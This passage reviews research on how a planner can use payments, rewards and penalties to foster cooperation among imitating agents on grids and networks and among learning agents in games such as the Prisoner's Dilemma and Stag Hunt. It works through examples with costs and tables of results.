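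In this population, a payment works by making a cooperator score well, so that its neighbours copy it, whether or not the planner would pay them to cooperate too. One payment can therefore change the behaviour of several agents, though some of them may not score as well without a payment of their own.

### Cooperators and defectors on a grid

In *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies*, Han, Lynch and colleagues (2018) simulated 10,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid. Opposite edges joined up, so every agent had four neighbours. Each agent started as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability.

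In every generation, each agent plays a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with each of its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets b against a cooperator, and every other payoff is zero. Han and colleagues set b to 1.8, so greed is 0.8 and fear is zero. An agent's score is the sum of its payoffs plus anything the planner pays it. All agents then simultaneously copy their highest-scoring neighbour's strategy, unless their own score is higher.

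A lone defector in a field of cooperators scores 4 × 1.8 = 7.2, while its four neighbours score 3 each and the cooperators beyond them score 4. Without payments, all four neighbours copy the defector, making five defectors in total.

The planner can pay cooperators an amount θ under the global or the local rule introduced earlier. Under the global rule, it pays every cooperator whenever the number of cooperators is at or below a threshold. Under the local rule, it pays a cooperator if at most n of its four neighbours cooperate, so it pays every cooperator if n is 4 and only those with at least one defecting neighbour if n is 3.

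With n = 3, the planner pays every cooperator that has at least one defecting neighbour. In the first generation, a cooperator has one with probability 15/16, so the planner pays about 4,700 of the roughly 5,000 cooperators. The local rule becomes selective only later, when most of the grid cooperates and few cooperators still have a defecting neighbour.

### Payments that stop too early

With θ = 4.5 and a global threshold of 25%, 50% or 75%, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Payments helped cooperation spread until it passed the threshold and the planner stopped paying. Defectors then outscored their neighbours again, and cooperation declined until the payments resumed, so the planner kept spending without securing lasting cooperation.

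High levels of cooperation required a threshold above about 85%. With a threshold of 100%, the planner paid until no defectors were left to copy, and then never had to pay again. Payments can end permanently only if agents never try defection on their own initiative. Han and colleagues report that their results also hold when agents occasionally experiment, as long as the experiments are rare enough for the population to settle between them.

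The local rule can fail in a different way. With θ = 5.5 and n at 2 or less, the population settled into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors that the planner had to support in every generation. With n = 3 or n = 4, everyone soon cooperated. Trying to save money by not paying cooperators with three cooperating neighbours therefore leaves the planner paying indefinitely.

### How large a payment has to be

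The lone defector also shows how much the planner needs to pay. Suppose it pays every cooperator θ. The defector still scores 4b, its neighbours score 3 + θ, and the cooperators beyond them score 4 + θ. At b = 1.8, there are three possibilities:

- If θ is below 4b − 4 = 3.2, the neighbours copy the defector.
- If θ is between 3.2 and 4.2, the neighbours keep cooperating because they can see other cooperators that outscore the defector. But the defector outscores all its own neighbours, so it keeps defecting.
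- If θ is above 4b − 3 = 4.2, the defector copies its neighbours and starts cooperating.

The local rule with n = 3 needs a larger payment, at least 4b − 2 = 5.2. A smaller payment can fail when two defectors touch diagonally. Two cooperators are then next to both defectors and have only two cooperating neighbours each. If θ is 5, those two cooperators score 7, the defectors score 7.2, and the defectors' other neighbours score 8. The defectors therefore become cooperators, while the two cooperators between them become defectors. In the next generation they all switch back. The planner pays six cooperators 5 each in every generation, and there are always two defectors.

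Paying every cooperator avoids this trap because the two cooperators in the middle can then see others further away that score 9. For payments between 4.2 and 5.2, this therefore costs less in the end than paying only the cooperators with a defecting neighbour.

Paying only one of the lone defector's neighbours would backfire. If the planner pays that neighbour a little over 4.2, the defector copies it and starts cooperating. But the other three neighbours score 3, see the defector's 7.2 and start defecting, which leaves three defectors instead of one.

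### What the rules cost

When both payments are large enough to work, n = 3 costs much less than paying every cooperator. As cooperation spreads, fewer cooperators have a defecting neighbour, so the cost of n = 3 falls while the cost of paying every cooperator rises.

Han and colleagues give totals for a version with random copying. Agent A picks a neighbour B at random and copies it with probability

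1/(1 + e^((f_A − f_B)/K))

where f_A and f_B are their scores and K measures the noise. At K = 0.3, an agent copies a neighbour that scored 1 more with a probability of about 97%, and one that scored 1 less with a probability of about 3%. Such mistakes break up the repeating patterns, so a payment of 3 was enough for full cooperation, though it took longer to arrive. The total cost was about 220,000 with n = 3 and 2.1 million when the planner paid every cooperator.

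A planner that can see individual scores can save a little more. Han and colleagues tested a rule that pays a cooperator only if its best-scoring neighbour is a defector with a higher score, and pays just enough for the cooperator to overtake that defector. Around a lone defector, the rule makes four payments of slightly more than 4.2 each, or about 16.8 in total, compared with at least 20.8 for n = 3. A second rule adds money where a neighbouring defector would otherwise copy another defector. In the simulations, both rules cost slightly less than n = 3, and the second cost the least.

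Even under these rules, the planner spends more than necessary. It could pay one neighbour of the lone defector slightly more than 4.2, which would convert the defector. It could then pay slightly more than 3.2 to each of the two cooperators diagonal to the defector on the side opposite that neighbour. Their scores would keep the defector's other three neighbours cooperating without any payment to those three. The total is about 10.6.

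*Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?* (2021) found that neighbourhood-based payments could cost more in total than the best population-based ones in the ultimatum game. In this game, one agent proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

### Networks with hubs

At b = 1.8, no defector on a grid can score more than 7.2. But many real networks have hubs, agents with far more links than most. A defecting hub with 100 cooperating neighbours scores 180, and a neighbour with only two or three links would need an enormous payment to outscore it.

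Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019), in *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks*, simulated the same game among 5,000 agents with an average of four links each. They used scale-free networks, in which most agents have few links and a few have very many, and built them in two ways. In the first, each new agent is more likely to link to agents that already have many links. In the second, each new agent links to both ends of an existing link, which makes the network highly clustered, meaning that an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other.

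In the clustered networks, the global rule worked with very small payments. Without payments, defectors were likely to take over if the best-connected agents started as defectors. A small payment at any point during the decline in cooperation was enough to reverse it and lead to full cooperation. Paying more, or continuing to pay once more than half of the population cooperated, mostly wasted money.

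In the networks with little clustering, cooperation was already high without payments, and some payments reduced it. These payments were large enough to sustain cooperators in a part of the network where defectors dominated, but too small to convert the defectors. Each surviving cooperator kept giving its defecting neighbours 1.8 per generation, so those defectors kept scoring highly and being imitated. A smaller payment would have let the cooperators there disappear, leaving the defectors with nobody to exploit, while a much larger one would have let the cooperators win. Increasing θ from a low level could therefore reduce cooperation before raising it.

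The effect of the payments depends on how long the planner waits. Cimpeanu and colleagues stopped their simulations after 75 generations and averaged the last 25, but many of the harmful cycles would have ended in full cooperation after about 250 generations. The payments therefore reduced cooperation for a long time but not necessarily for ever, although continuing them until the cycles ended would have cost far more than most planners could afford.

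The local rule reduced cooperation over a wider range of settings than any other rule tested, probably because it directs money to cooperators with few cooperating neighbours, who are the most likely to be benefiting defectors. But it could also produce full cooperation in settings where this was difficult with the other rules, if the planner paid nearly every cooperator with a defecting neighbour enough to convert the defectors.

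Paying only the hubs, which many agents can copy, achieved almost nothing in the networks with little clustering. Most hubs were already cooperating, and the remaining defectors survived around poorly connected agents that the hubs' success didn't influence. In the clustered networks, paying only the hubs sometimes produced full cooperation cheaply, but if the hubs started as defectors, only a very large payment could make them cooperate. Cimpeanu and colleagues concluded that ignoring poorly connected agents makes payments unprofitable or even futile in both kinds of network.

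They recommend combining the two criteria when the planner doesn't know how clustered the network is. The planner then pays cooperators that have few cooperating neighbours, except those with very few links. This almost eliminated the harmful cycles, but cooperation increased somewhat less. Clustering is common in social networks, where friends of friends are often friends, so the harmful case may be less common in human groups than in other networks.

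### The smallest payment for a desired level of cooperation

All these rules aim for high cooperation at a low cost. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead asked which payment maximises welfare after subtracting the planner's spending. They began with a population without a grid, in which any agent can meet and copy any other, because this case has exact formulas.

The agents play the Donation Game, with cost c and benefit b. In a population of N agents with i cooperators, a defector can meet i cooperators, but a cooperator can meet only i − 1, since it can't meet itself. The average payoff from cooperating minus the average payoff from defecting is therefore

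δ = −(c + b/(N − 1))

This disadvantage is the same however many agents cooperate. A payment of θ to each cooperator changes the difference to δ + θ.

Agents copy each other at random, with a bias towards higher scores. The strength of this bias is the selection intensity, β. In any mixed population, the chance of gaining one cooperator in the next step is e^(β(δ + θ)) times the chance of losing one. For a single cooperator to take over a population of defectors, or a single defector to take over a population of cooperators, the population has to pass through all N − 1 mixed states. Multiplying the ratios for these states gives

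(chance that a lone cooperator takes over) / (chance that a lone defector takes over) = e^(β(N − 1)(δ + θ))

If new strategies appear only rarely, the population spends nearly all its time in full cooperation or full defection, and this ratio gives the odds of finding it in full cooperation. A planner who wants a long-run cooperation level of at least ω needs the ratio to be at least ω/(1 − ω). Taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient payment:

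θ₀ = −δ + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β)

Suppose b = 2, c = 1, N = 100 and β = 1, and the planner wants 90% cooperation. The first term is 1 + 2/99, or about 1.020, and the second is (ln 9)/99, or about 0.022. The planner therefore has to pay each cooperator about 1.042, nearly all of which compensates for the cost of cooperating.

| Payment per cooperator | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | less than 0.001% |
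| 1.00 | 12% |
| 1.02 | 50% |
| 1.042 | 90% |
| 1.07 | 99% |

A planner gets almost no cooperation if it underestimates the cost of cooperation by a tenth, and nearly full cooperation if it overestimates the cost by the same amount. The change is less abrupt if agents are less sensitive to scores. At β = 0.1, the second term is ten times larger, and 90% cooperation requires a payment of about 1.24.

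### The payment that maximises welfare

As before, a is the efficiency of payments, and welfare is net of the planner's spending. Nguyen and colleagues measure a policy's welfare effect by introducing a single mutant, which is equally likely to be a cooperator among defectors or a defector among cooperators. They then add up welfare over the steps until every agent has the same strategy.

In a 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues proved that the best payment by this measure is either zero or close to −δ/a, the amount that exactly offsets the disadvantage of cooperating. When the best payment isn't zero, it gets closer to −δ/a as selection gets stronger. The table applies their formulas to the example above, for payments that arrive in full and for payments that lose a fifth on the way.

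| Planner's aim | Payment at a = 1 | Cooperation | Payment at a = 0.8 | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cooperation at the lowest cost | 1.04 | 90% | 1.30 | 90% |
| Highest welfare | about 1.06 | 97% | about 1.27 | about 40% |
| Most cooperation | no upper limit | approaches 100% | no upper limit | approaches 100% |

The cheapest payment that achieves 90% cooperation and the payment that maximises welfare differ by only about 2%. But cooperation changes so abruptly around these values that, at a = 0.8, the population cooperates less than half of the time under the welfare-maximising payment. If a is below about 0.76, paying nothing maximises welfare.

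These results depend heavily on the fact that the measure stops counting once everyone has the same strategy. A payment of −δ/a makes cooperating and defecting equally rewarding, so copying favours neither strategy and the population drifts between mixed states for a long time, adding to the total at every step. A payment of 2 makes full cooperation practically certain, but the population gets there quickly, and at a = 1 the measure reaches only 79% of its maximum. With no payment, the population practically always ends in full defection, yet the measure still reaches 68%. A planner that cares about what the agents earn after they all adopt the same strategy should put much more weight on which strategy that is.

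The 2026 paper also compares rewards with penalties on defectors. The best penalty was usually zero, and Nguyen and colleagues had to make the benefit of cooperation 25 times its cost to find an exception. With 100 agents, rewards produce higher welfare than equally efficient penalties of the same size whenever efficiency exceeds about 0.09.

### Welfare on the grid

The 2025 study also added the welfare measure to the simulations of 10,000 agents on a grid. Under the local rule with n = 3, among payments that got more than 90% of agents to cooperate, the cheapest was about 2.6 per cooperator and the best for welfare was about 3.0. To maximise welfare, the planner would therefore have to pay each eligible cooperator about 15% more than the cheapest policy requires. With n = 4, the welfare-maximising payment was also larger than the cheapest.

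Under the global rule, when a was at most 1 and the threshold was set so that the planner paid every cooperator until none defected, the cheapest payment that worked also gave the highest welfare. With slightly lower thresholds, some larger payments gave higher welfare at about the same level of cooperation. For a above 1, welfare kept rising with the payment, as it does without a grid.

Nguyen and colleagues plotted cost and welfare on scales from 0 to 1, so their results identify the best payments but not how much welfare a planner loses by choosing the cheapest. Both 2.6 and 3.0 are far below the 5.2 that Han and colleagues derived for agents that always copy the best scorer, and close to the payment of 3 that was enough with random copying. The 2025 study used both ways of copying and doesn't specify which one produced 2.6 and 3.0.

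The last few defectors may not be worth converting. The lone defector and its four neighbours score 19.2 in total, and they would score 20 if it cooperated, so converting it adds only 0.8 per generation. If payments are pure transfers, they don't reduce total welfare, and the conversion is a net gain. If half of each payment is lost, the planner has to spend 41.6 to raise the four neighbours' scores by 5.2 each, and 20.8 of that disappears. It then takes 26 generations for the gain from the conversion to make up the loss.

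### Paying agents that reward or punish others

A planner can also pay agents for influencing their neighbours. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) added two types of agent, punishers and rewarders, to a 100-by-100 grid. Both types cooperate and give up some of their own payoff, punishers to reduce the payoffs of defectors and rewarders to increase the payoffs of cooperators. The planner could pay any combination of punishers, rewarders and plain cooperators.

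Paying only plain cooperators produced about as much cooperation as paying nobody. Paying both punishers and rewarders produced the most, and extending the payments to plain cooperators reduced it. Plain cooperators don't hold back defectors, so subsidising them helps them compete with the punishers and rewarders that do. When punishments and rewards were weak, so that an agent gave up 0.6 in payoff to change a neighbour's payoff by 1 or less, cooperation died out under every policy. The policies produced different results only when the change was 3.

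This result differs from the earlier simulations, where paying plain cooperators worked very well, but the dilemma is harsher here, with greed and fear both equal to 1. A large enough payment would still work, because plain cooperators would then outscore any defector, so the finding applies to more moderate payments.

The best policy for cooperation was again not the best for welfare. Punishers did the most to sustain cooperation, but each punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the defector. A reward adds to welfare whenever the recipient gains more than the rewarder spends. A planner trying to raise welfare therefore did better by paying rewarders than punishers, and once it was paying rewarders, paying punishers as well added almost nothing.

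## Learning programs rewarded by a planner

A learner changes in response to its own rewards, rather than by copying its neighbours as agents on a grid do. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to build such a learner. The learner has a policy, which gives the probability of each action and depends on numbers called parameters. After each episode of play, the learner shifts its parameters in the direction that is expected to increase its reward.

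A planner can also learn, by trying different payments and keeping those that raise welfare. Baumann and colleagues explain why this is difficult with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents have already acted when the planner pays them, so the welfare from that episode, excluding the payments, is the same whether it pays 0 or 3. The planner therefore can't tell which payment is better. A payment affects welfare only later, by changing the learners' parameters. The planner could treat a learner's whole training as a single trial, but it would then need a great many training runs to learn anything.

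### Looking one step ahead

Baumann and colleagues therefore let the planner maximise the welfare it expects after the learners' next adjustment. Learner i has parameters θᵢ. It expects a payoff of Vᵢ from the game and Vᵢᵖ from the planner, which is negative if the planner punishes it. The planner assumes that each learner moves a small step in the direction that increases the sum of the two:

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ(∇ᵢVᵢ + ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)

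Here ηᵢ is the size of the learner's steps, and ∇ᵢ means the slope with respect to its parameters. Welfare V is the sum of the Vᵢ. If the steps are small, welfare after them is approximately

V + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV

The planner has its own parameters, θₚ, which determine its rewards and punishments. To improve them, it needs the slope of this expression with respect to θₚ. The terms V, ∇ᵢV and ∇ᵢVᵢ depend only on the game and the learners' current policies, so their slopes are zero. Only ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ responds to the planner's parameters, which leaves

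Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ(∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ) · ∇ᵢV

The term in brackets measures how the planner affects learner i's incentive to change, and the last term measures how much welfare would rise if that learner did change.

Suppose two learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with probability 0.25, and the planner gives one of them an extra reward x for cooperating. In the experiments, a single parameter sets the learner's probability of cooperating, p, which rises by p(1 − p), or about 0.19, per unit of the parameter. Without the extra reward, cooperating lowers the learner's own payoff by 1, and it raises welfare by 2. The learner's push towards cooperation is therefore 0.19 × (x − 1), and the planner's push towards a higher x is 0.19 × (0.19 × 2), or about 0.07, before multiplying by the step sizes. The planner raises x, and the learner starts to cooperate more once x exceeds 1.

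The same calculation shows why the planner should start early. If the learner cooperates only 1% of the time, small changes in its parameter have almost no effect on its behaviour, so the planner's push is about 360 times weaker.

### Two learners over 4,000 episodes

Baumann and colleagues tested the method on pairs of learners that started with a 25% probability of cooperating. The planner saw both actions and could then reward or punish each learner by up to 3. In all three games, mutual cooperation gives each learner 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. These payoffs match the background tables for the Prisoner's Dilemma but differ slightly for the other two games.

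| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator | 4, 0 | 3.5, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Mutual cooperation without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation with a planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation 4,000 episodes after the planner stops | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Welfare without a planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
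| Welfare with a planner | 5.98 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| Welfare 4,000 episodes after the planner stops | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |

These figures are averages over ten runs, and the welfare figures exclude the planner's rewards and punishments. In Chicken, the planner makes mutual cooperation much more common but raises welfare by only about a tenth, because one learner would have given way even without the planner.

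The planner also got ten learners to cooperate in a larger Prisoner's Dilemma. But each learner had only one parameter, and games with many moves take much longer to learn. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) extended the tests to a coin-collecting game, where each training run lasted 250,000 episodes.

### Switching the planner off

The effect of stopping the planner depends on whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation collapsed. In Chicken, a learner gains by defecting whenever its partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time, so cooperation also fell, by amounts that varied widely between runs. In the Stag Hunt, each learner was cooperating because the other did, and it still had that reason after the planner stopped.

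The Stag Hunt learners needed help only because both began by cooperating 25% of the time. With these payoffs, a learner gains by cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than half the time. Once the planner has pushed both learners past one half, it can stop rewarding them, so the total reward it gives is limited.

In the other two games, the planner has to stay, but it needs to intervene less and less. Early in the Prisoner's Dilemma runs, it rewarded cooperation, and greed and fear soon fell below zero. Once the learners nearly always cooperated, it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on punishing defection. The threat of punishment was still needed, but the learners defected so rarely that the amount of reward and punishment the planner handed out per episode approached zero.

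Over all 4,000 episodes, rewards and punishments averaged 0.77 per episode in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.41 in Chicken and 0.45 in the Stag Hunt. Their cost had a weight of only 0.0002 relative to welfare in the planner's objective, so these experiments don't show how the planner would behave if its interventions were expensive.

### Redistribution and rough estimates

Baumann and colleagues also tested a revenue-neutral planner. Mutual cooperation was 98.9% in Chicken, 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2% in the Stag Hunt. The standard deviation in the Stag Hunt was 45 percentage points, as it would be if seven runs had nearly full cooperation and three had almost none.

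Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution works best in Chicken because the planner there mainly has to prevent one learner from exploiting the other. In the Stag Hunt, the planner would do better to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less attractive, which redistribution cannot do.

Yet redistribution could have worked in the Stag Hunt, since moving 1.5 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator would make cooperation dominant. The planner may instead have failed because it looks only one step ahead. With these payoffs, a lone cooperator and a lone defector together get 2, the same as two defectors. If both learners nearly always defect, more cooperation by one of them adds almost nothing to welfare, so the planner has little reason to encourage it.

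Baumann and colleagues' main results also assume that the planner can calculate the slopes exactly. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52% in Chicken, but stayed at 96% in the Stag Hunt. The planner also handed out four to eleven times as much reward. Imprecise incentives do less damage in the Stag Hunt because once the learners get close enough to mutual cooperation, the game's own payoffs lead them the rest of the way.

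### Changing the goal of one learner

A planner with no limit on the extra reward it can give out can always make the learners' interests identical by giving each one the sum of the others' rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would have to give out 6 per episode for as long as both learners cooperated. But someone who builds one of the learners can have the same effect on that learner without any extra reward from a planner, by including its partner's reward in its goal.

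Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested this targeted intervention. Their prosocial learner maximises

(1 − α) × its own reward + α × its partner's reward

A selfish learner has α = 0, and one that weighs both rewards equally has α = 0.5. In the background Stag Hunt, a learner with α = 0.5 values mutual cooperation at 4, mutual defection at 1, and both one-sided outcomes at 1.5. Cooperating is therefore its dominant strategy, and its selfish partner then learns to cooperate too.

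In other Stag Hunts, a prosocial learner may still forage to avoid the risk of hunting alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer ran experiments in which each learner received a reward of 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging, and an amount that they varied for hunting alone. If the reward for hunting alone is −2, a selfish learner should hunt only if its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. For a learner with α = 0.5, the threshold is 37.5%, because its reward also falls when its partner hunts alone. The two learners are then more likely to end up hunting together, but they can still fail to do so. In these experiments, making one learner prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

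Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any two-player Stag Hunt of this kind, making either learner more prosocial enlarges the range of starting beliefs that lead to mutual cooperation. The owner of a single learner therefore has a selfish reason to make it prosocial, since it also earns more when both cooperate.

The owner has no such reason when the partner is greedy. Cooperation is also dominant for a learner with α = 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, but its partner's best reply is to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prosocial learner then gets a lower payoff than under mutual defection, and its partner's gain exceeds the gain in total welfare. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this exploitation and suggest strategies that cooperate only if the partner does.

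Even without greed, one prosocial learner can have too little influence on a larger group. In a star network of five learners, where four were linked only to the one in the centre, making the central learner prosocial greatly increased the chance that all would hunt. When all five were linked to each other, one prosocial learner made little difference.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested a game in which five learners choose effort levels from 0 to 5 and the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit. Coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial. If several learners are at the lowest level, extra effort by only one of them helps nobody, so even a learner that cares about the others has no reason to try harder.

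The learners must also be able to discover the good outcome. In one grid game, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, while a ripe one gave 2 points to both learners. The learners often came across ripe plants while exploring at random, and making one learner prosocial helped both learn to wait. In another game, a stag followed the nearest learner and hurt anyone who met it alone. The learners rarely reached it together by accident, so even a prosocial learner learned to run away, and making only one learner prosocial helped little.

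### Steering learners that have no regret

Baumann and colleagues' planner predicts how learners will respond by assuming how they update. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) instead ask what a planner can guarantee if it knows the game but knows nothing about the learners except that their regret grows slowly.

A learner's regret after T rounds is the most it could have earned by using one fixed strategy throughout, minus what it actually earned. The comparison keeps the other agents' behaviour and the planner's payment rules as they were. In symbols,

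regret = maxₓ Σₜ vₜ(x) − Σₜ vₜ(xₜ)

where xₜ is the strategy it used in round t, and vₜ gives its payoff in that round including payments. Suppose a learner in the background Stag Hunt defects for 100 rounds while its partner cooperates in 80 of them. It earns 80 × 3 + 20 × 1 = 260. Always cooperating would have earned it 320, so its regret is 60. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round approaches zero. Many standard methods achieve this, with total regret that grows roughly as the square root of T.

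Learners can have no regret and still fail to cooperate. Two learners that always defect in the Stag Hunt have no regret, because each would have earned less by cooperating while the other defected.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that a planner with a fixed total budget cannot be sure of moving no-regret learners to a better equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, for example, the learners can keep defecting without regret while mutual defection remains an equilibrium under the planner's current promises. To break that equilibrium, the planner must promise one of them more than 1 for cooperating alone. The learners can then play that outcome, forcing the planner to pay. Each payment exceeds 1, so a budget of B covers fewer than B of them. If the game is long enough, those rounds and any regret they cause are a negligible part of the total, so the learners can defect almost all the time and still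 qualify as no-regret learners.

Baumann and colleagues' planner still achieved lasting cooperation in the Stag Hunt and then stopped paying. This is consistent with the proof, because the proof allows for any low-regret learners, including ones that behave as if designed to use up the planner's budget. Learners that gradually adjust a single parameter do not return to defection once they have left it.

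A planner that wants a guarantee for all no-regret learners must therefore let its total spending grow, but its average payment per round can still approach zero. For simultaneous games with payoffs between 0 and 1, Zhang, Farina and colleagues combine two payments. The first gives each learner 1 if it plays its part in the desired equilibrium and someone else does not. Promising this payment costs nothing among rational players, because nobody deviates. The second is a small bonus each learner gets whenever it plays its part, which makes doing so strictly better than any alternative.

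The bonus limits how often learners can deviate. Each deviation adds at least the bonus to a learner's regret, so if regret is at most √T, the learner can deviate at most √T divided by the bonus times. A larger bonus produces fewer deviations but costs more when nobody deviates. With two learners, a bonus of 1/T^¼ balances the two:

| Rounds | Bonus | Most rounds in which a learner can deviate | Highest average payment to a learner | Highest total payment to a learner |
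|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 10% | 0.200 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 3.2% | 0.063 | 63,000 |
| 100 million | 0.010 | 1% | 0.020 | 2 million |

The planner doesn't need the bonus in the Stag Hunt. If it promises each learner 1.5 for cooperating alone, cooperation is already better by at least 0.5 whatever the partner does. A learner whose regret over T rounds is at most √T can defect at most 2√T times. Over a million rounds, the planner pays each learner at most 0.003 per round on average.

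The guarantee applies only to equilibria of the original game, so it doesn't cover mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, the right to impose penalties matters more than how cleverly the planner learns. A planner that can only make payments still has to pay the full 2 in every round, whereas Baumann and colleagues' planner spent almost nothing in the end because it could also punish.

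Steering is harder in games with several moves if the planner sees only the moves that the learners actually make. Zhang, Farina and colleagues construct a Stag Hunt with n players in which only a rarely reached situation allows the planner to reward someone for hunting alone without also paying everyone in the good equilibrium. That reward must be larger than about n/2, so no fixed limit on payments per round is enough for all such games. Steering works again if the limit can grow with the number of rounds, T, but the bound on the average payment shrinks only as 1/T^⅛, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. These are worst-case results, and in most of the games the researchers tested, a limit of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard learning method exactly to the desired equilibrium.

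### When learners hide their parameters or payoffs

Baumann and colleagues' update uses each learner's parameters, which the learner may have reason to conceal. They suggest that the planner build a model of each learner, choosing the parameters that make the learner's observed actions most likely. They left testing this for later work.

*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) avoids the problem by targeting the payoffs. Its planner records what the agents do and earn, and uses the records to estimate each action's long-run value for the agent and the group. Where the agent's best action differs from the group's, the planner adjusts the incentives until the two match. It doesn't need a model of how the agents learn, because it tries to make cooperation the best choice for any agent that pursues its own reward. In repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt,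 with the same payoffs as the background tables, the planner removed both greed and fear.

Guresti and colleagues also tested the planner in Escape Room, a game in which some agents must each give up 1 to pull a lever so that the others can leave and gain 10 each. With five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the planner reached the highest possible total of 3 × 10 − 2 = 28. With ten agents, five of whom must pull the lever, it reached the maximum of 45. An earlier planner, which takes into account how the learners will update, also reached 28 in the smaller game. Its developers had reported that it reached 45 in the larger game, but it did poorly there when Guresti and colleagues ran it.

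In a third game, apples grow only if someone clears away waste, but the game rewards agents only for picking apples. With two agents, IQ-Flow's planner could give extra rewards to both, but it learned that rewarding only the one that cleaned was enough. The earlier planner rewarded both.

Training was not entirely stable, and Guresti and colleagues had to restart the agents every 1,000 episodes to keep their behaviour from drifting away from the incentives. Once trained, however, the incentives still worked when frozen, and new agents under them learned much faster and earned more than agents that simply shared all their rewards.

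IQ-Flow still requires access to the agents' rewards. Without that access, the planner has to infer the agents' preferences from their behaviour. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, explain why the planner can't measure an agent's preference simply by raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it. A no-regret learner responds to all its past payments as well as the current one, so it may switch too early or too late.

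Instead, the planner keeps adjusting the payments to minimize the most the agent can earn, while the agent keeps looking for the best action. On average, this process settles where all actions are equally rewarding. If one action then needs 0.3 more in payment than another, the agent values it 0.3 less. With several agents, the planner uses signals to learn about each one separately. It learns only the differences in how an agent values its actions, which is all it needs to predict the agent's choices.

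Their planner then steers the agents, and it may keep paying them indefinitely if the results are worth the money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a planner that values the agents' total payoff from the game as much as its own money should keep paying for mutual cooperation.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several moves, where the planner knows the rules but not the agents' payoffs and sees only what happens in each round. The planner alternates between testing the agents to learn their payoffs and steering them, and its average payments still approach zero. This answers a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues left open. The method requires each agent to keep a separate record for each of the planner's signals, so that what it learns during a test doesn't affect its behaviour during steering. Programs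 can work this way, but people and most ordinary learners carry over what they have learned.

Experimenting to find out what agents want also makes outcomes worse while it lasts. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) therefore measures the planner's regret by adding up the squared differences between the actual social cost and the lowest possible one. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner revises its incentives once per "season", using noisy observations of how the agents behaved in earlier seasons.

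### Rewards that change

A payment that works can stop working if the game's payoffs change. A payment of 1.5 is enough in the background Prisoner's Dilemma, but if all payoffs double, greed and fear rise to 2 and the same payment is too small.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, January 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method that adjusts incentives automatically without a central planner. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it earned. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus that amount. The protocol adds the lowest reply to the first agent's reward and subtracts the same amount from the neighbour's.

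Suppose an agent keeps defecting on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It reports 4, and its partner, which has averaged 0, replies with −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. The protocol swaps their payoffs, which makes cooperating dominant. If all payoffs grow, the transfer grows automatically.

The transfer is smaller when defection is rare. If the partner has averaged just under 3, the transfer is only slightly more than 1, which is barely enough to remove greed and fear.

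Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with three other methods by which agents reward or penalise each other. The tests included a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, coin-collecting games with two and four agents, and a game in which twelve agents harvest apples that grow back only if enough are left. With constant rewards, DRIVE and a method that exchanges fixed tokens did about equally well in the larger games. The researchers then multiplied the rewards by a factor that rose steadily to 5, increased them in steps, or let them decay to less than 2% of their original value. Cooperation under DRIVE hardly changed. The fixed-token method did much worse in nearly all cases, and sometimes worse than no incentives at all. When rewards fluctuated and briefly came close to zero, cooperation under DRIVE fell and then recovered.

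The theory covers only changes that multiply or shift everyone's rewards equally. If only one agent's rewards grew tenfold, that agent might look like an exploiter just because its rewards were larger.

DRIVE also relies on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply can impose an undeserved penalty. Under the formula, the agent that sends the false reply gains whatever the other loses, so a selfish agent has a reason to understate its average. Although the protocol removes the reason to defect in the game and nobody has to set the payments, someone still has to enforce honest reporting.

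### Learners that anticipate the planner

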